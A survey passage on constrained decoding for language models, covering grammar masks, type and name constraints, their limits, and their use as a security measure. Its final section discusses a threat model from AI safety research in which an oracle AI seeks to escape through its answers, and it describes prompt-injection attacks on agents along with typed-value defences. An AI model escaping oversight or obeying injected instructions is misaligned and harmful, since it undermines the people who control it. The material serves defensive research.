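A schema with a field for reasoning avoids this limit, but the model still has to write its reasoning inside quoted strings and brackets. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this extra work is hardest for models with fewer than three billion parameters, and that the worrying outcome is a wrong answer that fits the schema. The order of the fields also matters. OpenAI's example schema for a question about two numbers puts the reasoning steps before the answer.

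### Constraining only part of the text

Banerjee and colleagues' decoder, CRANE, leaves the model unconstrained until it writes an opening marker, such as `<<`. The mask then applies until the closing marker, `>>`. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer between the two markers.

They tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables instead of numbers, where the answer is a formula. These are averages over nine models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters:

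| Method | Correct | Valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no mask | 27.0% | 86.0% |
| Direct answer, mask | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| Worked steps, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Worked steps, mask on the formula (CRANE) | 36.7% | 93.7% |

In the first two rows, where the models mostly answered directly, the mask didn't make answers worse on average. The models that wrote out their steps did better, and applying a mask to the formula improved their results further. Part of that further improvement came from excluding variables that didn't appear in the problem, which is a rule beyond syntax.

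In a second test, three models translated reasoning problems into formal logic. The grammar allowed comments, so a model could reason in them even with the mask on from the start. Ordinary constrained decoding scored higher than unconstrained reasoning for all three models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.4% with ordinary constrained decoding, 32.0% with unconstrained reasoning, and 46.3% with CRANE.

CRANE loses part of the guarantee, however, because the mask never turns on if the model never writes the opening marker. Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models*, aimed to guarantee that every output ends with a valid answer, whatever comes before it.

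The obvious grammar, any text followed by an answer, is useless as a mask because the next token could always belong to the free text. The mask therefore allows every token except the end marker, which it blocks until a valid answer has appeared. In preliminary experiments, a model that didn't produce a valid answer by itself always ran on to the token limit. SNOBOL4's matcher can handle a pattern anchored only at the end because the text is already finished and it can try every starting point, whereas a decoder has to choose where the answer starts before generating it.

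The simplest solution is to let the model finish, remove its end marker and then generate the answer under a mask. If the model keeps generating until it reaches the token limit, though, no room remains for an answer. Hammal and colleagues therefore also developed a method that keeps two texts. One continues freely, and the other branches off from it into a constrained answer, beginning with a phrase such as "The answer is:".

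The decoder decides where to branch by comparing the most probable token overall with the most probable token that could begin the answer. The penalty for branching is the difference between their probabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.1 halfway through a sentence, the penalty there is 0.5. If they are 0.5 and 0.45 at the end of the sentence, the penalty is 0.05, so the decoder drops its unfinished answer and starts a new one there. Whenever it completes an answer, it stores it and begins another.

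It is better to return the last answer than the one with the lowest penalty. On GSM8K, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 87.1% with the last answer and 24.1% with the lowest penalty, which tended to interrupt the calculation. The table shows a version that measures the penalty with logarithms, again for the instruction-trained 13B model:

| Task | No constraint | Answer only | Free reasoning, constrained answer |
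|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 84.9% | 16.1% | 87.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38.0% | 11.6% | 39.2% |
| ARC (science, multiple choice) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 77.2% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

An answer-only grammar sharply lowers accuracy on arithmetic but barely affects it on multiple-choice questions that mainly test knowledge. The small gains in the last column come at least partly from answers being easier for the scoring program to extract. Without the constraint, the model correctly concluded in one example that "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", but the program took the last number, 96, and marked the answer wrong. With the constraint, the model added "The answer is: 576."

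Developers can also separate the two tasks without a special decoder, by asking for an ordinary answer first and then a formatted version. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's writing quality fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and by 0.5 points when it wrote freely and reformatted the text in a second pass.

### Learned compliance and a fixed rule

A model can also learn to follow formats without any mask. OpenAI's August 2024 test of complex schemas, which compared training alone with training plus a mask, also included an older model:

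| Model | Outputs that fit the schema |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613, the older model | below 40% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, trained on complicated schemas | 93% |
| The same model with constrained decoding | 100% |

Most of the improvement came with the new model, but it can't all be attributed to the model's training on schemas, because the two models differ in other ways too. The last seven points came from the mask. OpenAI calls the model's behaviour inherently non-deterministic and says the constraint makes the output reliable.

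Besides unsupported schema features and outputs cut off at the token limit, the 100% figure also does not apply to refusals. When the model refuses an unsafe request, its reply contains a refusal instead of the required fields. This exception is deliberate, because a grammar that always required the fields would leave the model no valid way to decline.

Newer measurements show that a provider's schema feature doesn't always improve compliance. In a small test on 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues kept the prompt the same and turned on the provider's schema enforcement. The share of outputs that passed the JSON check rose from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. An exact mask can't make a finished output invalid, so the likely causes of the drop are unsupported schema features or interrupted outputs. The accuracy of the values changed little,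 by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for the three models tested.

*ExtractBench* (2026) tested the schema features of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on long documents. Each supported only part of JSON Schema, and accuracy sometimes fell even when the output was valid. No output was valid for financial filings with a 369-field schema, whether the feature was on or off.

A model that has learned to follow formats can follow one it has never seen, but it can also fail on a familiar one. A mask enforces its rules every time, but only those its engine supports. As models get better at following formats, the mask has fewer errors to prevent, but a model that complies 99.3% of the time, as GPT-5.4 did across Singh and colleagues' whole benchmark, would still produce about 7,000 invalid outputs in a million.

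### Training with the mask on

*GrammarRL* uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's choices among the outputs that a fixed grammar allows. For each input, the model randomly samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search supplies a fourth. An unchanged copy of the model then scores each output on how probable it is given the input, and on how probable the input is given the output. The second score is included because a bland output can be probable while leaving out most of the input's content. Training makes an output more likely if its combined score is above the average of the other three, and less likely if it is below.

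Both scores use unmasked probabilities. Rescaling after masking can make an unlikely token look probable, which would hide the problem that training is meant to correct.

The tests used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One task was to translate English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language. The others were to classify scientific abstracts and to find names in text. All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100, with the mask on throughout:

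| Task | 1B, before and after | 8B, before and after | 8B untrained, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 34.2 → 57.0 | 61.1 → 75.4 | 63.2 |
| Classification | 38.4 → 39.4 | 47.8 → 56.0 | 51.2 |
| Names | 43.5 → 57.8 | 75.2 → 78.7 | 85.7 |

Training improved greedy decoding in every case, but beam search without training was still better at finding names. Gains were consistent only when training used both scores. When the 8B model trained on the reverse score alone, its result for names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

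The trained model runs as fast as before, whereas beam search requires about three times as much generation. But the model has to be retrained for each new grammar, while a mask needs only the new rules.

### Finding the cause of a loss

*Inference for Reasoning Models* advises developers to compare the accuracy of the model they intend to use with and without the constraint. If the prompt and scoring stay the same, any difference is due to the mask. The losses of 1.6 points in Lee and colleagues' study and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B are differences of this kind, as are the gains that Nguyen and colleagues measured with a mask that covered only the answer.

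If answers are still worse with the mask off, the cause is the prompt or the model's training. The missing instructions that Kurt found are a fault in the prompt. The difference between open models and newer closed ones given the same request suggests that training is a cause, and GrammarRL shows that training can improve the answers without changing the mask.

GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.9% to 16.1% because the chosen grammar left no place for the model to write out its calculation. A more exact or faster mask would enforce the same omission, and even perfectly correcting the probabilities would only let the model choose among answers without written steps.

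## 2022–2026: extending the rules to names, types and program meaning

Many rules of programming languages can't be expressed in a context-free grammar, so a mask computed from one can't enforce them. The best-known example is the rule that a program must declare a name before using it. Floyd (1962), in *On the nonexistence of a phrase structure grammar for ALGOL 60*, proved that no grammar in BNF, the notation of the ALGOL 60 report, could define the language completely. The report therefore had to state some of the rules in prose.

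Zhang and colleagues give a modern version of the argument in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. It looks only at programs of the following shape, where w and v stand for names made up of the letters a and b:

```
declare w; use v
```

Such a program is valid exactly when w and v are the same name. Suppose a context-free grammar described all valid programs. By standard theorems, the language stays context-free if we keep only the strings that match a regular expression, such as one for this shape, and then delete the fixed words. This leaves the set of strings like `abb#abb`, in which a name is followed by `#` and a copy of itself. That set is known not to be context-free, so the grammar can't exist.

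The difficulty comes from the parser's stack, which returns letters in reverse order. After reading `abb`, the parser gets back `b`, `b`, `a`. It could check that the second name is the first one reversed, but to check for a copy it would first need the `a` at the bottom of the stack.

*Note on the proof of the non-existence of a phrase structure grammar* (Brown, 1963) pointed out a gap in Floyd's own proof, which assumed that every ALGOL program is a block (a group of statements with its own declarations). The argument from repeated names doesn't need that assumption because it considers programs of only one shape.

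SNOBOL4 patterns could get around the limit by calling functions during the match, as Gimpel's did to look up declared arrays. A decoder can similarly consult a record of names while the model writes.

### Looking up names

PICARD's SQL parser already compared column names with a list. *Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general interface for such checks, called a completion engine. It takes an unfinished program and returns a regular expression for what may come next. One layer of the engine comes automatically from the language's grammar. A programmer writes the other by hand for each language, and it can use the database's structure, the variables declared so far or the types of values.

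One example is the question of which city has the most departing flights, which requires a query that joins a table of airports to a table of flights. GPT-3 picked the right two columns but attributed each to the wrong table, so the query failed. With the completion engine, when the model writes `T1.`, the engine identifies T1 as an alias for the flights table, and the decoder allows only that table's columns.

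The engine works with whole words of the programming language, so the decoder uses Brzozowski derivatives to handle tokens that end partway through a word. The derivative of a pattern with respect to some text is a pattern for the text that can follow it. If the engine allows `name` or `nation`, the derivative with respect to `na` allows `me` or `tion`. The derivative with respect to `no` matches no string, so the decoder rejects a token that would produce `no`.

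Poesia and colleagues tested the method on SQL, on Vega-Lite (a notation for charts) and on SMCalFlow (a language for calendar requests). The models were GPT-3 and Codex, both from OpenAI and long out of date. "Valid" means that the output parsed, passed the type checks and ran:

| Model and language | Valid, no constraint | Valid, constraint | Correct, no constraint | Correct, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
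| GPT-3, SQL | 49% | 73% | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-3, Vega-Lite | 67% | 100% | 20% | 25% |
| Codex, SQL | 73% | 85% | 56% | 61% |
| Codex, Vega-Lite | 87% | 99% | 39% | 40% |
| Codex, SMCalFlow | 79% | 97% | 45% | 46% |

The constraint raised validity much more than correctness. On SMCalFlow, Codex improved far more when Poesia and colleagues chose the prompt's examples by how similar their programs were likely to be to the target program, instead of how similar the questions sounded. This raised its accuracy from 45% to 63% without any constraint. Better examples can correct a misunderstanding of the request, which the completion engine cannot detect. The constraint added only 8% to GPT-3's sampling time on average.

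### Grammars that grow with the program

A database's columns are known before the model writes its first token, but most programs declare names as they go along. Zhang and colleagues cover both cases with what they call decode-time grammars. One of their test languages is TileLang, which programmers use to write code for graphics processors. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to multiply two matrices, and it wrote:

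```
T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)
```

This line fits a grammar that allows any identifier in each position, but nothing in the program declares `ictensor_q_newQ`. Zhang and colleagues call such a name a ghost reference.

Their system leaves these positions in the grammar open until the model reaches them. In the notation of the list grammar, the prepared rule and its later additions look like this:

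```
prepared in advance:
<multiply> ::= T.gemm(<input>, <input>, <result>)

added once the program has declared three names:
<input>    ::= A_shared | B_shared
<result>   ::= C_local
```

During generation, the system repeats these steps:

1. When the model reaches a stretch of the program that refers to names, look up all the declared names of the right kind.
2. Insert them into the grammar as alternatives.
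3. Let XGrammar compile the new grammar and mask the model's tokens with it.
4. When the stretch is complete, add any names that it declares to the record.

Each of these grammars is context-free. The system avoids Floyd's limit by using a series of them, each dependent on the text before it. When a block of the program ends, the system removes that block's names from its record, so later code can't use them.

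If a query selects a column before the system has recorded any, the system falls back on a rule for free identifiers and provides no guarantee at that position. Once a later statement creates a table with a column c, a query on that table can only use c.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no finished program contains a ghost reference if the system has marked every position where a name can occur and XGrammar applies the inserted alternatives exactly. They tested the second condition with 90 strings that the grammars should allow and 772 that they shouldn't, and XGrammar classified all of them correctly. A programmer can write the marked rules, or a stronger model can derive them from sample programs. If a model derives them, a test program checks that the rules accept the samples and reject copies with invented names.

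### What the extra names are worth

In the main SQL experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered 30 questions from Spider three times each. When the grammar allowed any column name, all 90 queries contained a column that didn't exist. When it allowed only the columns of the table in question, all 90 returned the right result.

The free-naming score makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the same model did far better with no grammar, when 87% of its queries ran and 76% returned the right result. The rise from 76% to 100% is a fairer measure of what a user would gain, but even that depends on how much the grammar supplies. The rule that Zhang and colleagues print as their SQL example already contains the table's name, so the model has little left to do except choose a column.

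They also compared the mask with cheaper remedies on 60 samples:

| Method | Right result | Non-existent columns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Legal columns listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Up to four attempts | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Mask with the table's columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

Listing the columns in the prompt closed most of the gap, so the mask is mainly useful where the last few errors matter or where errors are hard to notice. Errors are hard to notice in CMake, a tool for building software, where eight of the 11 kinds of error that Zhang and colleagues observed produced no error message. For example, a misspelled variable silently becomes an empty string, so a program that retries after reported failures does not retry.

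Larger models also use names that don't exist, often because they are better at a similar language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 236 billion parameters, kept writing `T.Buffer`, a spelling from a related language, in TileLang programs instead of `T.Tensor`. With decode-time grammars, all 20 of its test programs used only names that existed, and 19 also computed the right numbers. The other program needed more memory than the processor had.

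The system generated 10.6% to 17.8% fewer tokens per second than XGrammar with a fixed grammar, and an average of 17.3% fewer than with no constraint.

### Why nobody can prepare all the grammars in advance

Floyd's result concerns a single grammar. Zhang and colleagues prove that having a program choose among many prepared grammars as the text grows can't work either if the number of grammars is finite and each allows a fixed set of names wherever the generated text can refer to a name.

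The system would have to allow every declared name and no undeclared one. If a program has declared only `apple` and must use a name next, the set of allowed names has to be exactly {`apple`}. If it has declared only `pear`, the set has to be exactly {`pear`}, and so on for every possible name. There are infinitely many possible names but only finitely many prepared sets, so at least two of these programs must share a set. Suppose the `apple` and `pear` programs do. If their shared set contains `apple`, the decoder can write `apple` in the program that declared only `pear`. If it doesn't, the decoder blocks the only valid name in the program that declared `apple`.

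The proof holds for any method of choosing among the grammars. It fails only if the number of possible names is limited, and then preparing the grammars soon becomes impractical as that number grows. With 20 possible names, there are more than a million sets of declared names, and each would need its own grammar.

### From names to types

Even when a name exists, its value may have the wrong type. Languages such as TypeScript give every expression a type, for instance number or string, and reject programs that use a value of the wrong type. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that failed type checks caused 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from the models they tested. Syntax errors caused only 6%, so even a perfect grammar would have left most of the errors.

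One of their examples is a function that stops in the middle of a call:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects a string, but `num` is a number. After `parseInt(num`, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but doesn't compile. An ordinary type checker would be little help here, because it checks complete programs. Rejecting `parseInt(num` would also be wrong, because the model could still write `num.toString()`, which is a string.

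The decoder must therefore check whether some continuation turns the expression into one of the required type. It searches a graph in which the points are types and the connections are operations. From number, the operation `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function with `()` leads to string. That is the required type, so the decoder allows `.toString`. No path begins with a comma, so it rejects `, 10)`.

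Mündler and colleagues tested six models with between 2 and 34 billion parameters on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They report that the type constraint more than halved compilation errors when models wrote or translated programs. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% on those tasks, but by 37% when models repaired code that didn't compile.

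### What an incomplete checker costs

A re-test of the same system with the same six models came to a different conclusion about correctness. In June 2026, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran every problem ten times at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens per program. These are the results for HumanEval at the lowest temperature:

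| Model | Passes tests, no constraint | Passes tests, type constraint | Compiles, no constraint | Compiles, type constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

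Programs generated under a type constraint can fail to compile more often than unconstrained ones. Most of these failures are programs that hit the time or token limit before they were finished. Apart from those, only 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid.

The main problem is that the checker rejects some valid programs. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the file. Biagiola and colleagues found that it would have blocked 982 of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that compiled.

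In one case the model was writing code to count palindromes and began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later. TypeScript permits this, but the decoder accepted the letters `is` and then blocked the rest because no such function existed yet. The model continued with `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program had the right types but gave wrong answers. In other cases, a similar detour led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens.

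The proof that a mask never lowers accuracy doesn't apply here, because it assumes the rules allow the correct answer. Better software would also reduce some of the losses. For Qwen2.5 32B, programs that ran out of time or tokens account for up to 3.5 of the 10 points lost, and checker crashes account for some of the rest.

Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs that the checker accepts. Qwen's score under the constraint rose by 5.3 points to about 77%, still below the 82% it reached without the constraint. Gemma 2 2B's two scores became equal, but mostly because its unconstrained score fell. The training had rewarded any program with correct types, whether or not it solved the problem.

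A third experiment used TOML, a configuration file format with a grammar simple enough for a complete checker. The constraint improved performance by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When Biagiola and colleagues removed features from the checker, performance dropped by as much as 97%. A constraint on types or names can thus make results worse unless it covers nearly everything the model is likely to write.

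### Restricting the language until every program runs

In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), Li, Rahili and Zhao of Netflix aimed to generate programs that would also run without errors. Their application is a video game in which a model writes new abilities for the characters during play, when no programmer is there to fix a script that crashes.

Their parser consists of many small grammars, one for each construct of the language, with slots for names and types. Where a string expression may begin, for example, the parser starts a small grammar for such expressions and fills its slots with the variables and functions that can produce a string. If several constructs are still possible, it follows all of them as branches of a tree and removes the ones the next piece of text rules out.

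The parser gives the decoder a regular expression for the next piece only, so both need the same way to tell where a piece ends. This is difficult for an integer, because after 12 the model could always add another digit. Li and colleagues solve this by including the following symbol in the expression. If the integer is the last argument of a function call, the expression includes the closing parenthesis, and the model ends the number by writing it.

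No checker can tell for every program in a general-purpose language whether it will finish. Li and colleagues therefore created a version of the scripting language Lua without recursive function calls, pointers that might point to nothing or lists that grow. The game limits how often a loop can repeat and how many effects can set each other off. They prove that under these restrictions, and with the 55 functions the game provides, every completed script runs to the end without an error.

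The guarantee doesn't cover whether the model finishes the script. Every failed generation failed because the model repeated itself until it reached the 1,500-token limit. The decoder produced 7.6 tokens per second with the constraint, compared with 18.9 without it.

An error-free script can still be a poor one, so Li and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score how well the scripts were written and whether they did what their descriptions promised. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with the constraint had the highest success rate and the best scores overall. But unconstrained Claude, with a chance to correct its errors, had 38 of its 80 results in the top range, while Qwen with the constraint and the same chance had 33. (Claude was judging its own work here, which may have helped it.)

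### Checking a property that a programmer defines

Nagy and colleagues built ChopChop so that a programmer could add a rule without building a new decoder. The programmer supplies a grammar and a function called a pruner, which takes a set of programs and removes those that break the rule.

Their introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. The text isn't lost yet, because the 2 could be the start of 21 or 221. A plus sign would fix it as the even number 2, so the decoder has to forbid that. ChopChop gets there in three steps:

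1. Build a description of all programs that begin with the text and the proposed token.
2. Apply the pruners, which here remove sums with even numbers and sums with odd totals.
3. Allow the token if any program remains.

The set of programs is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a finite structure that refers to itself, much as the rule for lists does. A pruner works directly on this structure without going through the programs one by one.

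One test asked three models to rewrite short formulas in a small invented language without changing what they compute. A list of algebraic rules, such as x + y = y + x, determined which programs counted as equivalent. Each model made 50 attempts:

| Decoder | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Grammar only | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| Grammar and equivalence | 45 | 41 | 38 |

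When constrained only by the grammar, CodeLlama 7B once wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable". In the invented language, words next to each other form a function call, so this sentence is a valid program. The equivalence check rules it out because the original formula contains no such names.

Equivalence comes closer to constraining content than any other rule in this section, since it concerns what a program computes. But it needs a reference program that is already correct, because every valid output will contain any mistake in the reference. The constraint can preserve the reference's meaning while the model improves its style.

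The checks took between about 50 and 560 milliseconds per token on average, depending on the model and task. CodeLlama 13B itself needed 81.

### Which properties a mask can enforce

To build a mask, a decoder must determine, for each possible next token, whether some continuation of the text would have the required property. Nagy and colleagues note that this can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide it in every case, even if a program can easily check the property on finished texts. For example, a computer can check a finished formal proof line by line. But when the text contains only a theorem and the word "Proof", deciding whether it can be completed means deciding whether the theorem has a proof, which no algorithm can do for every theorem.

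The layer also needs the relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues work out what their method can enforce with a record of names and of properties that never change after the declaration:

| Property | Can the record of names enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Every name exists | yes |
| Every name is of the right kind | yes |
| Declarations come before uses | yes, between separately generated stretches of the program |
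| Matrices have matching shapes | yes, if a matrix keeps the shape it was declared with |
| A property that can change holds, such as whether a variable has a value yet | no, this needs a program that follows the changes |
| The program finishes | not in general |
| The program computes the right values | not in general |

In one test, Qwen3-0.6B chose a matrix of the wrong shape 2.5% of the time when the mask checked only the kind of name. Adding the shapes to the record made this impossible. In another test, all eight programs it wrote for part of a neural network compiled, but only five computed the right numbers.

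Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to the last two rows of the table. It covers any property that depends only on what a program does when it runs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a zero, we could use it to find out whether any program P finishes. We would give the checker a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints a zero. The new program prints a zero only if P finishes, so the checker would be deciding whether P finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

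It follows that no mask for such a property can be both sound and complete. If one existed, we could decide the property for any finished program by checking whether the mask allowed the end marker. Designers can still have one of the two. Li and colleagues chose soundness, so their decoder can't write the many harmless programs that use recursion. ChopChop's type checker for TypeScript leans toward completeness and keeps some unfinished programs that have no valid continuation. An exact check at the end prevents invalid output, but the model can get stuck. In one example without the type check, a model declared a variable as constant and tried to change it several lines later. The type check would block the change but not the declaration. In such conflicts, the model tends to fill the remaining space with blank lines or comments.

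Even a short formula can be grammatical but have no value. In ordinary notation, X/(Y-Y) is an example, because Y-Y is always zero. The grammar in Griswold's sentence generator excludes it, since only a single variable can follow a division sign. But it allows X/Y, which is undefined whenever Y is zero, and the value of Y isn't in the text. A checker could use algebra to catch Y-Y, but it couldn't catch every possible division by zero, because no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether some choice of whole numbers makes it zero. Allowing division only by nonzero constants would be safe, but it would exclude most of the divisions that people want to write.

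A request in ordinary language raises a different problem. Suppose a user asks which city has the most airports, and the model writes this query:

```
SELECT City FROM Airports ORDER BY Elevation DESC LIMIT 1
```

The table and both columns exist, the types are right and the query runs, but it returns the city with the highest airport, which isn't what the user asked for. This error has nothing to do with undecidability, and anyone who knows the question and a little SQL can spot it at once. The mask doesn't block the query because its record contains the column names but nothing about what the user asked.

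## 2024–2026: what valid form secures when software acts on it

Software increasingly runs queries, sends emails or approves refunds based on a model's output before anyone has read it. A fixed grammar then keeps the data in a valid format and also limits what the model can make the software do. The protection this gives depends largely on how many outputs the grammar allows.

### Short closed lists

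The protection is strongest when an author lists every permitted output in advance. If a decoder can produce only three email addresses in the recipient field, nothing the model has read can make it write a different address there.

A closed list also limits how much information an output can carry. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so a choice among N outputs carries at most log2 N bits. In the example of the test taken by A to D, there are 15 non-empty sets of people who might have passed. The limit depends on how the grammar lets the model write these sets:

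| Permitted outputs | Number | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Each set once, in alphabetical order | 15 | 3.9 |
| Each set in any order, without repeats | 64 | 6 |
| Anything in the list grammar | infinite | no limit |
| Free text of 100 tokens, with Llama 3's vocabulary | 128,256 to the power of 100 | about 1,700 |

A reader learns the same amount about who passed from either of the first two rows. In the second row, the model can write (A,C) or (C,A), and its choice of order can convey up to about two more bits, such as part of a password. A single free-text field can convey far more extra information. If a schema has a closed field for the decision and an open one for comments, the limit on the closed field hardly matters.

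Restricting names has a similar effect inside a program. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that must name a buffer, a stored block of data. A mask that accepted any identifier left 32,451 possible tokens at the first step (about 15 bits). Using their record of declared names left only tokens that could begin the name of an existing buffer.

Limiting how many bits an output can carry does not limit the damage it can cause. A choice between "keep" and "delete" carries one bit, but the wrong choice can destroy a database. The limit also applies to each output separately, so 100 answers from the list of 15 can carry up to 391 bits.

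Most permitted values are longer than one token, so the decoder has to check them as a whole. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent (a model that can use tools) that may use only authorised tool names, recipients and web addresses. Suppose the permitted names are Alice and Bob, and the tokenizer splits them into `Al`, `ice`, `B` and `ob`. A mask that checked each position separately would also allow `Alob` and `Bice`. An ordinary decoder avoids this by allowing only `ice` after `Al`. This agent uses a diffusion model, which may write the second half first, so it stores the permitted sequences in a tree and checks the positions together.

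### Oracles with a fixed list of answers

Researchers had proposed closed lists as a safeguard against far more capable systems before language models became common. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Without a restriction, it would choose that answer.

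Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose answers only from a list that its designers have checked for dangerous ones. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The paper doesn't discuss grammars or token masks, but a mask could impose such a list on a language model.

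The list doesn't give the oracle any reason to answer correctly, so Armstrong and O'Rourke use a reward that depends on later events. If asked which of several stocks will do best next week, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for naming the worst and something in between for the others. For some questions, people have to set up a comparison. To judge advice on which research project to fund, they could fund the recommended project and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle for the difference in results.

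The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it also maximized later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose designers consider any five-bit message safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would come from a checked list of 32 messages, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

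Even a harmless-looking answer can change the facts it describes. In a simulation in the same paper, once a forecast is announced, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6, announcing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, making the forecast wrong. Announcing 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore do best to forecast 10.5, even though the announcement itself raises the profit from 6 to that figure. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle says anything.

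### Typed values between agents

Today's agents face a more ordinary danger called prompt injection. They read emails, web pages and product reviews written by strangers, and any of these can contain instructions aimed at the model. One defence splits the agent into a privileged model, which chooses the actions and never receives untrusted text, and an isolated model, which reads that text but has no tools.

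*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier designs of this kind, including CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the privileged model couldn't read anything the isolated model produced. This keeps instructions out but also prevents the agent from basing a decision on the text's content. Jacob and colleagues let four types of value through: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and choices from a fixed list. They enforce the format with the model providers' structured-output features.

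Their shopping agent, for example, never passes product reviews to the privileged model. The isolated model turns each review into two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. There are 121 possible pairs, so each review can convey at most 6.9 bits. For a calendar agent, the isolated model turns emails into a list of suggested time slots. For an agent that repairs software, it turns a bug report into a bug category and a list of suspicious files and line numbers.

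| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed values | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The repair agent had a third fewer successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to bug reports' heavy dependence on natural language. The zeros in the last column are weak evidence by themselves because each agent faced only one prepared attack text. A better argument is that a score of 7 or a line number contains no instruction for the privileged model to follow.

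This argument is slightly weaker than the limit for a closed list. A whole number without a maximum can encode a text of any length, and so can a long enough series of small numbers. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of such series for this reason. The designer also has to set a range for numbers before log2 N gives any limit.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version in *L3M*, a system developed at Amazon for running agents. In one example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A small program gives each report to a new model with no access to files or the network, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program reduces the reply to one of three fixed options, "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, a crash or a timeout counts as "unclear". A malicious report can therefore influence the main agent by at most log2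 3 (about 1.6) bits, provided that the timing of the reply reveals nothing more. The program checks the reply afterwards instead of using a mask, but the limit is the same.

None of these designs ensures that the values are true. As Eisenach and colleagues write, "a wrong no is still wrong". Jacob and colleagues state that their design doesn't prevent manipulation through misinformation or deception, and that an attacker could still get the isolated model to pass on misleading information.

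In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) work out what an attacker can do with false values of the right type. Their agent sees web pages with the untrusted parts hidden and can ask an isolated model questions about those parts. They assume that the attacker can make that model return any answer of the permitted type.

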